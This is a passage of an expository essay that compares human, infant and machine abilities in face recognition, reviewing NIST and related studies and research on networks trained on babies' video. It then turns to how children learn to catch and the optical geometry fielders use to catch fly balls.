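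A better-known comparison came in 2018, when Phillips and colleagues tested forensic face examiners, students and "super-recognizers" (people with exceptional natural ability) against four neural networks. The most recent network scored above the median forensic examiner. The test used only twenty pairs of photographs, chosen because people found them difficult. This put people at a disadvantage, so the test showed that machines could handle cases most people get wrong, but gave much less evidence of how often people or machines would fail on ordinary pictures. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) later ran newer algorithms on the same pairs.

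In October 2025, *Unlocking the power of partnership*, by Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, examined whether people can still add anything to machine face recognition. It analysed how 73 people and a neural network compared 84 pairs of photographs, half of which showed the same person. The participants were 27 forensic examiners, 32 students and 14 people who had attended a meeting of face identification specialists but had no training in the task. They had 30 seconds per pair and rated how sure they were on a five-point scale.

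The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher "same" rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.947, and some of the people scored higher.

Phillips and colleagues then averaged each person's ratings with the network's scores. This usually helped if the two were about equally accurate. A person could score up to 0.092 below the network, or as low as 0.855, and still improve the result. Including people who were much less accurate than that usually made the result worse than the network's alone. When they combined the network only with people accurate enough to help, and used the network's answers in place of everyone else's, the average accuracy rose to 0.969.

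A weaker judge can improve a stronger one's accuracy because the two make different mistakes, so a confident correct rating from one can outweigh a hesitant wrong one from the other. Pairs of well-matched people without a machine did about as well on average, though less reliably. These results suggest that adults have some skill at recognizing strangers' faces, and that machines aren't far better than them on every picture. But the method requires knowing each person's accuracy in advance, and a busy border post may not know it.

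The averaging also depends on people giving their ratings independently. Phillips and colleagues note that people supervising a system sometimes overrule its correct decisions, even when they know it is generally more accurate than they are.

### People checking a machine's mistakes

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (October 2026), Edakoth, Howard and colleagues studied the role of people who supervise the algorithms. They ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people, nearly nine million comparisons in total, and looked for pairs of different people that the algorithms rated as very similar. They grouped these pairs by the strictest threshold that would still accept them. Pairs in the loosest group would pass at a false match rate of one in 1,000 but not at one in 10,000, while those in the strictest group would pass at one in 100,000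 but not at one in a million.

The reviewers were 801 volunteers without training in face comparison. Each judged 12 pairs of faces on an iPad, nine showing different people and three showing the same person. They had no time limit and were not told what the algorithm had decided.

| Pairs shown | Share that reviewers called the same person |
|---|---|
| Strangers, loosest group | 8.5% |
| Strangers, strictest group | 21% |
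| Same person | 67% |

Reviewers caught most of the machine's false matches, including about 80% of the hardest. But stricter settings left them with harder cases, because the strangers the machine still matched looked more alike. In the strictest group, reviewers' error rates were also almost twice as high with one algorithm as with another that was about equally accurate by itself.

The volunteers confirmed only 67% of the true matches, which is the more worrying figure for anyone who wants a person to check every match. The rate was low partly because Edakoth and colleagues chose the same-person pairs with the lowest scores above the strictest threshold, and counted "I am not sure" as "different". The volunteers may also have come to expect mismatches, because three quarters of the pairs showed two different people. Most real travellers would be easier to confirm.

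The study is informative about what reviewers add to a system, as Edakoth and colleagues intended, but its table doesn't show whether the algorithms are better than people at recognizing faces. Because of how the researchers chose the pairs, each algorithm would get all 12 of its pairs right at a false match rate of one in a million, but all nine pairs of strangers wrong at one in 1,000. The photographs were all sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, and reviewers might do better or worse relative to the algorithms on poor ones.

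A program that recognizes strangers' faces better than the typical adult also does better than children, who are still improving at that task in their teens. But none of these experiments tested people on faces they know, which people recognize best, so the results don't show whether a program with one enrolled photograph could match someone looking at a colleague or a sister.

### Where the errors remain

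Face recognition systems are suited to a limited range of conditions, which Grother calls a capture envelope. One version allows the head to turn or tilt up or down by only 5 degrees, and to lean sideways by 8. Leading systems can now recognize faces well outside those limits. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with 10 algorithms. They returned it in first place for a photograph in shadow, one taken from 55 degrees above or below, and a full profile at 90 degrees. The algorithms failed on other photographs. One did not bring up the portrait among the top 50 candidates, and for another only one algorithm found it, in 15th place. All the photographs are of one man, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens. In Grother's measurements, turning the head further from the camera increases both false matches and false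 non-matches.

Very small pictures can match the wrong person rather than nobody. Grother shows one of 32 by 24 pixels getting a high score against a different person's face. This can happen when a system returns an embedding for every picture, however little the picture contains. He advises keeping images this small out of the network altogether.

Twins can limit face recognition even when the picture is perfect. Grother attributes the high scores between supposedly different people in searches of 12 million mugshots to twins and siblings, and to labelling errors in which one person appears under two names. About 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins, so any national gallery contains many. NIST (2022) published a separate report on whether algorithms can tell twins apart.

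Grother also lists children, injuries and the effects of many years of ageing among the remaining causes of error. He quotes Apple's description of Face ID, the system that unlocks its phones. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock someone's phone at about one in a million, but says it is higher for twins, for siblings who look alike and for children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. Children are therefore harder than adults for a machine to recognize, and they are also worse than adults at recognizing strangers.

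Error rates also vary with people's place of origin, age and sex. In December 2019, NIST reported that in many algorithms, groups differed much more in false matches than in false non-matches. Poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height can cause false non-matches, where the system fails to match two pictures of the same person, and better photography would help. False matches between strangers vary across groups even in excellent pictures, for example because the training set contained too few people from one group.

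An average error rate for a whole population doesn't show differences between groups. Grother gives measurements for one algorithm, with the threshold set for about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. Among men aged 20 to 35, the algorithm falsely matched two strangers born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two born in Ghana about once in 1,550. At those rates, searching a gallery of 10,000 men of the same age and origin as the person searched for would return an average of 0.4 false candidates for a Polish man and more than six for a Ghanaian.

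Some people try to cause errors. Grother distinguishes impersonation, in which someone aims for a high score against another person's photograph, from evasion, in which someone who is already enrolled changes their appearance to get a low score. Evasion works against searches because the system has no advance indication that the person will appear. A subtler method is morphing, which blends two people's faces into one picture. If a passport office accepts the blend, both people may be able to travel on the document. Programs can learn to detect blends made by a method they were trained on, but they are not good at detecting blends made by new methods. Detection is more reliable at the border, where the system can also compare the passport picture with a live one.

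A robot would face several of these difficulties at once. The NIST results above come from police, visa and border photographs, for which someone usually positioned the camera or asked the person to look at it. A robot moving around a house would see people from below, in profile, half hidden by a door and blurred by its own motion. The closest evidence comes from surveillance images. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, report that when images are poor, systems with near-perfect accuracy on good images can return a false match in more than 20% of searches for people who aren't enrolled. But a household robot might need to know only five people, could look again a second later, and could use their voices. Its task would be much more like an infant's than a border officer's, and with only five faces to compare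 against, it would have few chances to make a false match.

### Faces under 32 pixels

Pangelinan and colleagues' work also helps check Brooks's remark that people easily recognize someone from a picture less than 32 pixels on a side, and do it better than programs. They took mugshots of 2,123 men, shrank them to 18 by 18 or 14 by 14 pixels and enlarged them again. At 18 by 18 pixels, the eyes are about six pixels apart, and the picture contains about as much detail as a five-week-old gets from her mother's face. Ten separately trained copies of one network then searched for each man in a gallery of 12,926 people. The gallery photographs were taken earlier than the ones used for searching, so the networks had to match each man to a younger version of himself, as in Brooks's example.

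With one enrolled photograph per person, all ten networks chose the same person for 99.9% of the original pictures, 78% of the 18-pixel pictures and 28% of the 14-pixel ones. When all ten agreed, they were almost always right, even at the smallest size, where they were correct 97% of the time. Enrolling four photographs per person raised agreement to 89% for the 18-pixel pictures and 37% for the 14-pixel ones.

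Programs can identify people from pictures well under 32 pixels wide, and from a larger group than an experimenter could reasonably ask a person to memorize. But in the same study, this ability was fragile in ordinary use. When Pangelinan and colleagues kept a threshold they had set on good pictures, the system accepted fewer than 2% of the enrolled men once the pictures became bad enough. Low resolution had lowered all the scores, including those for correct matches. Counting votes from ten networks avoided the problem, since agreement doesn't depend on a fixed score.

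The pictures were also easier to recognize than real-world ones because they started as sharp, frontal mugshots with even lighting. All the men were Black, so the results may not apply to other groups. Most importantly, no people took the test. Brooks was probably thinking of friends and famous people, whom viewers know from many pictures or meetings, whereas the networks had one to four photographs of each man.

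A fair test would take photographs of people who work together, shrink them to 18 pixels, and ask both their colleagues and a program to name them from the same list. The program could have one reference photograph of each person in the first round and several hundred in the second. I expect the colleagues to win the first round, but the second is hard to predict. Brooks's claim remains plausible for small pictures of familiar people. For strangers, the general claim that people recognize faces better than programs was already doubtful in 2018, when the best network in the Phillips study outscored most forensic examiners.

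### Infants and machines on the same task

No published experiment appears to have given infants and a face recognition system the same test, so no direct measurement supports the claim that machines recognize faces less well than infants do.

Researchers could base such a test on the experiment in which three-month-olds saw several views of a stranger's face and then a new view of that face beside a new person's. A program would get the same pictures, blurred to match an infant's eyesight, and choose whichever of the two final faces was closer to the earlier ones. They would then compare how the program's choices and the infants' average looking times changed as the faces became more similar or turned further away.

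A modern system would very probably choose correctly almost every time, since picking between two people is far easier than finding one among 12 million. But although the infant and the program would see the same pictures during the test, the infant would previously have spent a few hundred hours looking at a handful of people, while the program would have been trained on photographs of up to two million people.

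## Learning faces from an infant's amount of experience

Machines recognize strangers' faces far more accurately than infants probably ever will, but infants might need less experience to learn. An infant's few hundred hours of looking at faces can't be compared directly with the 42 million photographs in the largest public training set, because hours and photographs are different units.

### Hours of looking and numbers of photographs

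By 11 months, an infant has had a face in view for about 620 hours. That is about 450,000 pictures at one every five seconds, slightly fewer than in the smallest public training set described earlier. At 30 frames per second, a common video rate, it is 67 million, more than in the largest. Neither conversion is correct, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and add little new information.

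An infant's experience is also concentrated on a few people. The three most familiar take up most of those 620 hours, an average of more than 100 hours each. The largest set, by contrast, averages 21 photographs of each of its two million people.

The number of people a network is trained on affects what it has to learn. A network that must tell two million people apart has to use the small differences between strangers who look alike. If it only had to tell eight apart, it could rely on a beard, a pair of glasses and a few hairstyles, and would then do badly with anyone else. Newborns seem to take a similar shortcut, since they stop preferring their mother's face when a headscarf hides her hair.

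Seeing the same few objects repeatedly may also help a learner generalize from few examples. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) argues this using head-camera video of infants' mealtimes. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Linda Smith said in a 2018 lecture that babies learn a lot about a few things, such as their mother's face and the family dog, and very little about lots of others. She was confident that machines could learn a category from one example if researchers gave them the images from infants' head cameras. Researchers have since trained many networks on such images, with mixed results.

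### Networks trained on babies' video

Much of this research uses two video collections, SAYCam and BabyView. SAYCam contains about 470 hours from three children, recorded for around two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. BabyView began with 868 hours from 31 families. The project's *Dataset* page lists 1,428 hours for the second release and a goal of 4,000 hours, about as much as one child sees in a year.

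Most of the networks are self-supervised, meaning they learn from the video without labels. In one common method, the network receives two altered versions of the same frame, such as different crops, and training makes their embeddings more alike. Researchers then freeze the network and train a simple classifier on its output, using labelled pictures. If the classifier does well, the network has learned something useful about what the pictures show.

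Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks in this way on video from each SAYCam child separately. They compared these networks with one trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *The BabyView dataset*, did the same with a newer method and more video.

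Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used speech as well. They trained a network to bring the embedding of a video frame close to the embedding of the words spoken at that moment, and to push mismatched frames and words apart. To test the network, they gave it a word and four pictures to choose from. When they shuffled the training data so that words no longer went with the right frames, its accuracy fell to chance.

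In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on pairs of video frames a fraction of a second apart. The network receives all of the first frame and a tenth of the second, and learns to fill in the rest. To find an object after training, the researchers make a small patch of it appear to move, and treat everything the network predicts will move with the patch as part of the same object. This requires no labelled examples.

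| Study | Training video | Task | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orhan and Lake | 194 hours, one child | Nine tasks with objects, places and image regions | 70% of the comparison network's performance, on average | Network trained on ImageNet |
| Vong and colleagues | 61 hours, one child | Choose the picture that fits a word, out of four | 61.6% (chance is 25%) | 66.7% for CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images |
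| Long and colleagues | 868 hours of BabyView, plus SAYCam | Label ImageNet photographs | 53.3% | 77.6% for the same design trained on ImageNet |
| Aw and colleagues | 868 hours of BabyView | Say which of two points is farther away | Over 90% | Similar to systems trained specifically to judge depth |

Vong and colleagues' network comes surprisingly close to CLIP given how much less data it had, but the test pictures were frames from the same child's recordings. On pictures of single objects against a white background, CLIP scored 99.4% and the child-trained network scored 34.7%, as it had learned what a ball looks like in one family's home but much less about balls in general.

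Counting images is misleading. Long and colleagues trained their network on about 16 million frames from the babies' video, more than ten times the number of photographs in ImageNet, yet it did much worse than a network trained on ImageNet. Video from cameras worn by adults gave nearly the same score as the babies' video, so the problem was not specific to infants. Everyday life contains far fewer kinds of things than a collection that people assembled to be varied.

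Long and colleagues extended the trend in their results and estimated that the network would need more than 10 million hours of such video to label the photographs as well as people do, or more than 2,500 years at 4,000 hours a year. The estimate goes thousands of times beyond the data, so the exact number means little, but it suggests that more video alone would not have closed the gap. Matching people's performance on ImageNet is also a higher standard than any infant meets, since toddlers can't name everything in it.

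The 2026 network has closed much of the gap on other tasks. Aw and colleagues found that it did about as well on most of them when trained on 132 hours from a single child as on all 868 hours. It followed motion and found the edges of objects nearly as well as several systems trained on labelled examples. So an infant's amount of video is enough for a machine to learn some of what infants see. But this network doesn't name objects, so its success doesn't overturn the earlier estimate. The researchers also had to write the procedures that extract each answer from it.

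The networks also had less to learn from than the children did. The 61 hours that Vong and colleagues used are about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period. Orhan and Lake point out that children also touch and hear things and choose what to do next, while a network can only process a recording of what a child chose to do. The networks' scores may therefore underestimate what a machine could learn from everything an infant experiences.

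None of these four studies reports testing whether the network can tell one person's face from another's. Vong and colleagues' 22 test words include "hand" and "foot" but not "face". *Detecting social information in a dense database of infants' natural visual experience* measures how often faces appear in nearly 1,700 SAYCam videos, but not whose they are. Privacy may be one reason for the lack of face tests, because researchers who use BabyView must agree not to re-identify the people in it. They could still test a trained network on public photographs of other people.

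The object results may not predict what such a test would find. Two women's faces belong to the same category and differ less than a cup and a cat do, so a network that is poor at telling categories of objects apart could be even worse at telling faces apart. Or it could do better with faces, because they take up so much of a young infant's view.

### Starting with blurred pictures

Infants have blurry vision in their first months. *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* (Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the blur helps them learn to process faces.

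Children treated for cataracts (a clouding of the eye's lens) have lasting trouble with the arrangement of features in a face. The usual explanation is that they missed a critical period for learning it. Vogelsang and colleagues suggest instead that these children skip the blurred stage of vision because their eyes are already much sharper than a newborn's when they start seeing. In a sharp picture, a small detail such as the shape of an eyebrow may be enough to recognize someone. Blur removes such details, so the learner has to combine information from across the face.

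They tested the idea by training neural networks on faces that were blurred at first and sharp later. According to *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025), units in the first layer of these networks came to respond to larger areas of the picture, and the networks recognized faces across different levels of blur better than networks trained in several other orders did.

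This advantage in robustness would help with pictures like the shrunken mugshots that caused trouble for ordinary systems, but it isn't evidence that a network needs fewer faces if it starts with blurred ones. The experiment also can't show why the cataract patients have trouble, since they all both missed early visual experience and started late with sharper eyes. The National Eye Institute, which funded the research, says the findings suggest that children might benefit if their sight improved more gradually after surgery, though a trial of that would provide much stronger evidence than any network experiment.

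The proposal has had a mixed reception. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019) questioned it in a reply titled *Potential upside of high initial visual acuity?* Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) extended the idea to objects, and report in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* that it helps a network learn object categories. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) adds other features of early vision, such as weak colour and scenes that change slowly.

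### Upside-down faces

Turning a picture upside down makes a face much harder to recognize, more so than it does other objects. Psychologists call this the face inversion effect and often treat it as a sign that the brain processes faces in a special way. If that processing were inborn, it might explain how infants can recognize faces after so little practice.

Researchers control everything a network is trained on, so they can use networks to test whether practice alone is enough to produce the face inversion effect. Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the effect in VGG-Face, a network trained to identify people. Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, also varied how much face experience their networks received. The more upright faces from one group a network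 was trained on, the more inversion impaired its recognition, and the larger its disadvantage with faces from other groups. Guy and colleagues note that both effects also grow as children develop.

The inversion effect is poor evidence for an inborn face mechanism, since a network without one can develop the same weakness with upside-down faces. The result also fits the finding that picture books of Chinese faces kept Caucasian infants from losing their ability to tell such faces apart. But it doesn't show that networks learn from as little experience as infants do, because a network can develop this weakness after seeing many more people than any infant has met.

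### Infants and models watching the same videos

According to a 2023 account from New York University, its researchers showed 11-month-olds videos over Zoom and ran neural networks on the same videos. The videos showed simple animated shapes, not faces, and the six tasks concerned what the shapes were trying to do. For example, a shape might repeatedly go to one of two objects. If the objects then change places, a viewer who thinks the shape wants that object will expect it to go to the object's new location.

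The researchers compared the infants' looking times with a measure of surprise that they calculated for the models. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes one such measure for testing physical understanding. The model predicts the next part of a video, and its surprise is the difference between the prediction and what the video shows. Given one video of a possible event and one of an impossible event, the model is correct if its surprise is higher for the impossible event.

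The infants looked longer when a shape's behaviour didn't fit its apparent goal, while the models showed no sign of understanding goals. The infants did better than the models of that time, and the design is fairer than most because neither infants nor models had to speak or follow instructions.

The six tasks have little bearing on how well a machine or an infant recognizes faces, however, because the shapes had no human faces and the viewer didn't need to recognize a person from one picture to the next. A system that fails all six might still match passport photographs almost perfectly. The infants had also spent 11 months watching people reach for things, so the result doesn't show that they needed less experience than the models to understand goals.

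### Whether evolution trained infants in advance

A common reply to claims that infants learn efficiently is that their brains were shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution among animals that could see, while a network usually starts with random numbers. On this view, counting an infant's experience from birth leaves out most of the training.

The reply has some support. Newborns follow face-like patterns within minutes of birth, so something already directs their attention towards faces. This helps them learn, because a baby who keeps looking at faces collects the right training data without anyone selecting it. Developers select the data for a network when they gather photographs of faces, crop them and sort them by name.

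But an infant can't have inherited knowledge of what her own mother looks like. What she inherits must be more general, and it probably doesn't include much detailed knowledge, because genes have limited room for it. Aw and colleagues argue that the inheritance could be quite compact: a network structure, a way of learning and some fixed procedures for using what the network learns. Their model starts with all of these and learns the rest from video. The macaques that grew up without seeing faces never developed normal face areas, which also suggests that inheritance isn't enough.

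Orhan and Lake's results weaken the reply a little further. Their networks learned broad categories of objects from one child's video with hardly any built-in assumptions about the world, so at least some of what infants learn doesn't seem to need much help from evolution. Orhan and Lake acknowledge that the brain may be unable to use the networks' training method, in which case infants might need more inborn help than the networks did.

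Machines also have a kind of inheritance. Engineers spent decades discarding designs and training formulas that didn't work, and the count of photographs leaves this out. If evolution counts as training for the infant, this trial and error should count as training for the machine, but no one has a sensible way to add either to a number of hours or pictures.

It is easier to compare how much a machine and an infant each need to see to learn one new face. Once trained, a system needs less. It can enrol a stranger from a single photograph and find that person again among millions, while the three-month-olds in Pascalis's experiment saw several views of a stranger and then only had to tell her from one other person. Infants need less only if the count includes the faces each had already seen. Even that is inferred from how infants do with a few familiar people, because no one appears to have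 trained a network on as many faces as an infant sees and tested it on the same task.

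## How people catch a ball, and when children learn to

Catching is easier to score than recognizing a face, because the ball ends up either in the hands or on the ground. Catching also develops much later. Infants turn towards face-like patterns within minutes of birth, but they don't catch hold of a moving object until they are about four months old. Most children can't catch a tossed ball cleanly in their hands until they are six or seven.

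### Infants reach ahead of moving objects

In experiments published in 1980 and 1983, the psychologist Claes von Hofsten found that infants reach ahead of a moving toy. If they reached for its current position, they would usually arrive too late. According to a summary in *Predictive action in infancy* (von Hofsten, Vishton and colleagues, 1998), infants begin to catch moving objects as soon as they can grasp stationary ones, at about 18 weeks. They start moving the arm before the object is within reach, and they aim for a place where the hand and the object can meet.

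In the 1980 experiment, infants aimed accurately on their first attempt at an object moving at 30 centimetres per second (about 1 kilometre per hour), so they had not learned to aim by trial and error during the session. But the object always travelled on the same circular path, and infants tended to watch it go round before reaching for it. To succeed, they only had to expect it to keep its speed.

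The 1998 experiments tested whether six-month-olds also expect an object to keep its direction. A machine moved a small teddy bear diagonally down a large board at 40 centimetres per second. At the centre, the bear either continued straight or stopped for a tenth of a second and turned onto the other diagonal. The two kinds of trial were equally common and came in random order, so the infants couldn't learn which to expect. The bear came within reach only after passing the centre, so an infant had to start reaching before seeing which way it would go.

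The infants' heads and hands moved as if the bear would go straight. When it turned, their heads kept following the straight path for at least 200 milliseconds. Reaction time could explain some of that delay, but not the direction of the reaches. The infants kept expecting straight motion even after repeatedly seeing the bear turn.

In looking-time experiments, however, when an object moves out of sight on a straight line and reappears well away from that line, infants under eight months look no longer than if it had stayed on course. Von Hofsten and colleagues suggest that infants have several separate systems for representing how objects move. If so, an expectation can guide an infant's reach without affecting how long the infant looks.

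Touching a moving object comes earlier than holding on to it. Fagard, Spelke and von Hofsten (2009), in *Reaching and grasping a moving object in 6-, 8-, and 10-month-old infants*, fixed small toys to the end of a rod that swung them past 21 infants at 30 centimetres per second. When infants tried for the toy, they touched it 62% of the time if it came from the right and 74% if it came from the left, with no significant difference between the ages. The ages differed in how often a touch led to a grasp:

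| Age | Touches that ended in a grasp, toy from the right | Toy from the left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60% | 75% |
| 8 months | 68% | 86% |
| 10 months | 98% | 95% |

Each row comes from only six to eight infants. The six-month-olds usually reached with the hand nearer to the approaching toy, missed it, and grasped it with the other hand as it went by. Starting with the far hand is easier because the infant can wait for the toy instead of chasing it. Infants use the far hand more often as the toy gets faster. This may help explain why they are more likely to intercept fast targets than slow ones, a result that *Manual interception of moving targets* (Port, Lee and colleagues, 1997) attributes to von Hofsten.

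A toy that crosses in front of an infant stays at a fairly constant distance, but when a ball comes straight at the infant, the infant has to judge how far away it is. *Three- to eight-month-old infants' catching under monocular and binocular vision* reports that infants increasingly use both eyes to time their reach for such a ball. By seven or eight months, the ball's size still affected when they started to move if one eye was covered, but no longer did if both eyes were open.

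By ten months, an infant can intercept and grasp a slow toy quite dependably. But in the rod experiments, the toy couldn't fall or bounce out of the infant's hand, and it repeatedly passed within arm's reach at nose height. Children have none of this help with a tossed ball, and they take several more years to learn to catch one.

### From trapping a ball to catching it

Haywood and Getchell write in *Understand the development of catching skills* that a young child who is new to catching holds both arms out stiffly and traps the ball against the chest, often turning away with eyes closed as it arrives. When the child does catch it, this is often because the thrower landed the ball in the child's arms. A skilled catcher takes the ball in the hands and lets them give to absorb its force gradually. The skilled catcher also moves to meet the ball, and points the fingers up for a high ball and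 down for a low one.

Therapists and teachers have tests for these steps. The Inspired Treehouse, a website for parents, gives a timeline based on the Peabody Developmental Motor Scales, which therapists use to check whether a child is behind others of the same age. At two, a child tries to pull a ball tossed from 5 feet (1.5 metres) in towards the chest. At three, the child catches one from that distance with the hands alone, and at four and a half does the same with a tennis ball.

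Larger tests suggest that many children take longer. Pienaar, Monyeki and colleagues (2022), in *Age and Sex Differences in the State and Relationships*, gave 636 South African children the catching task from the Test of Gross Motor Development (TGMD-2), in which an adult tosses a ball underhand. One of its criteria is that the child catches the ball with the hands only:

| Age | South African children who met the criterion | TGMD-2 norm |
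|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 48% |
| 6 | 48% | 51% |
| 7 | 71% | Lower than in South Africa |
| 8 | 86% | Lower than in South Africa |

Nearly all of the five-year-olds already held their hands ready and reached for the ball correctly, so most of them had difficulty with closing their hands on it. The low figure for five-year-olds comes from only 63 children. Across all ages, boys caught an average of 3.39 balls out of five and girls 3.26, a difference that could be due to chance.

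The tasks differ, which may explain why the results at five look inconsistent with the Peabody timeline. The standard TGMD-2 toss comes from about 15 feet (4.6 metres), three times as far as the Peabody toss. A child who can catch a ball tossed from close by may well drop one that arrives faster and less predictably.

One-handed catching is harder. *Children's One-Hand Catching as a Function of Age, Gender, and Ball Location* (1992) describes an experiment in which 240 children aged 5 to 12 each tried to catch 24 tennis balls tossed from 9 feet (2.7 metres). Older children caught more, and success also depended on whether the ball came to the waist, to the shoulder, above the head or out to the side. Even very young children generally turned their hand the right way for each location, so they could see roughly where the ball was going before they had learned to catch well.

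Another common test, the Movement Assessment Battery for Children (MABC-2), gets harder with age in the same order. Children of seven and eight throw a ball at a wall and catch it with both hands, and may let it bounce on the floor first. At nine and ten they have to catch it without a bounce, and from 11 they use one hand (Smits-Engelsman, Jelsma and Coetzee, 2022, *Do We Drop the Ball When We Measure Ball Skills*).

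Most children can catch a ball with one hand by their early teens. In *Increased Throwing Accuracy Improves Children's Catching Performance in a Ball-Catching Task* (Dirksen, De Lussanet and colleagues, 2016), 18 volunteers aged 11 to 15 threw a tennis ball at a wall 2 metres away and caught it with the throwing hand. They made ten attempts with each hand. Sixteen of them caught at least 15 of the 20 balls, and the other two caught 4 and 10. Children who threw more accurately also caught more, probably because their throws came back easier to catch. The test therefore measures throwing as well as catching.

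### A tossed tennis ball and a thrown baseball

Going by these results, a typical child can catch a gently tossed tennis ball in two hands at about four and a half from very close range, and probably at six or seven from a few metres. Children can catch it reliably in one hand at around 11. None of the tests used a thrown baseball, so there is no comparable age for that, but some arithmetic shows how much harder it is.

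Suppose an adult tosses a tennis ball at 5 metres per second from 4.6 metres away, and a young player throws a baseball at 20 metres per second from 18 metres. Both balls are in the air for about 0.9 seconds, so the child has the same time to react. But the tennis ball takes 20 milliseconds to travel the width of a 10-centimetre hand, while the baseball takes only 5, so the fingers have to close at a much more exact moment. The baseball is also about two and a half times as heavy. Since energy grows with the square of speed, it arrives with

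2.5 × (20 / 5)<sup>2</sup> = 40

times the energy. A glove makes the target larger and softens the impact, but a child who still turns away from a tennis ball isn't ready for this.

Throws that go off target are harder still. Haywood and Getchell describe research in which children aged 11 and 12 moved their bodies correctly in response to a small ball about 80% of the time. They adjusted their hands properly only 40% of the time when the ball came straight to them, and less than 10% of the time when it went to various places around them. These figures are for correct movements, not catches, but they suggest that the hands are the last part of the skill to mature. *Hand-Eye Coordination in School Age Children*, an advice page for parents, notes that children aged six to nine may judge a ball's speed well but its direction badly.

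The child who catches baseballs better than a robot is therefore probably at least eight or nine and has practised. Age alone does not guarantee skill. *Grasping in One-Handed Catching in Relation to Performance* describes an experiment in which a machine launched balls at 11 people, who tried to catch them with one hand. The worst caught 2% of the balls and the best 85%, and their ages did not explain the difference. Everyone did better when the ball was in the air for longer.

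### The geometry of a fly ball

In baseball, an outfielder trying to catch a fly ball (a ball hit high into the air) may start many metres from where it will land. The fielder can tell where to run by watching the ball's elevation, without knowing its speed, the angle at which it was hit or the strength of gravity.

Suppose the ball leaves the bat at the fielder's eye level, with horizontal speed v and vertical speed u, and ignore air drag. Its height after t seconds is

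y = ut − gt<sup>2</sup>/2

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The ball returns to eye level after T = 2u/g seconds, so u = gT/2, and the height can also be written as

y = (gt/2)(T − t)

A fielder who is already standing at the landing place sees the ball at a horizontal distance of v(T − t), because the ball has T − t seconds left to cover that distance. The tangent of the elevation angle is the height divided by the horizontal distance. The factor T − t cancels, which leaves

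tan(elevation) = gt/(2v)

This rises from zero at a constant rate, g/(2v), for the whole flight. With a horizontal speed of 15 metres per second and a vertical speed of 20, the rate is 9.81/30, or about 0.33 per second. The flight lasts about 4.1 seconds, and the ball lands 61 metres away.

The tangent does not rise steadily for a fielder standing in the wrong place. The table gives its value for three fielders who stand still while this ball is in the air:

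| Time since the hit | 10 metres too close to the batter | At the landing place | 10 metres too far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 seconds | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 3 seconds | 2.57 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

If a fielder is too close, the tangent rises faster and faster and the ball passes overhead after about 3.4 seconds, so the fielder has to run back. If a fielder is too far back, the tangent rises more slowly and then falls as the ball drops in front, so the fielder has to run forward.

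The same rule works for a moving fielder. If the fielder who is 10 metres too far back runs forward at 2.45 metres per second, the gap between fielder and ball closes at 17.45 metres per second and reaches zero just as the ball comes down. The tangent then rises at 9.81/(2 × 17.45), or 0.28 per second, which is lower than 0.33 but still constant for the whole flight. A fielder who keeps adjusting speed to hold the rate steady will meet the ball without working out where it will land.

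### Three accounts of how fielders do it

The physicist Seville Chapman published this analysis in 1968. It is now called optical acceleration cancellation (OAC), because a fielder who keeps the rate constant keeps the tangent's acceleration at zero. According to *Paradoxical popups* (2008), it is the only mechanism that studies of catching have supported for balls hit straight towards the fielder. Researchers have also found evidence of it in dogs catching Frisbees, and mobile robots have used it successfully.

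Chapman's rule covers running forward and back, but most fly balls also go to one side. In 2006, McLeod, Reed and Dienes added a second rule for how fast the fielder's gaze turns sideways to stay on the ball. The gaze either doesn't turn at all or turns at a constant rate, depending on the ball's sideways speed relative to the fielder. They describe Chapman's rule as keeping the elevation angle increasing at a decreasing rate. In the example above, the angle itself rises by 18 degrees in the first second but by only 11 in the third. A simulated fielder that followed both rules took the same paths as real fielders chasing balls on the same trajectories.

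In 1995, McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed a different account, the linear optical trajectory (LOT), in which fielders run so that the ball appears to climb along a straight line. The tangent of the ball's elevation angle stays in a fixed ratio to the tangent of its sideways angle, measured from where the ball started. This one rule covers both directions, whereas OAC needs a separate rule for sideways movement.

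The third account, trajectory prediction, is the most intuitive of the three. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes Saxberg's version, in which the fielder perceives the ball's initial direction, speed and angle and uses them to mentally simulate its flight. The fielder can then run to the predicted place and wait.

Willie Mays's catch in the 1954 World Series seems to favour prediction, because a fielder can't adjust to an angle he isn't watching. Mays turned his back to home plate, ran at full speed and caught the ball over his shoulder. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* describes an argument by Chodosh and colleagues that real fielders, like Mays, look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there as fast as they can and wait. But Brown University (2010), in a press release on research into fly balls, points out that the catch is famous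 because fielders rarely turn their backs on the ball. Oudejans, Michaels and colleagues (1999), in *Shedding some light on catching in the dark*, found that catchers follow the ball with their eyes and head, as OAC and LOT both require.

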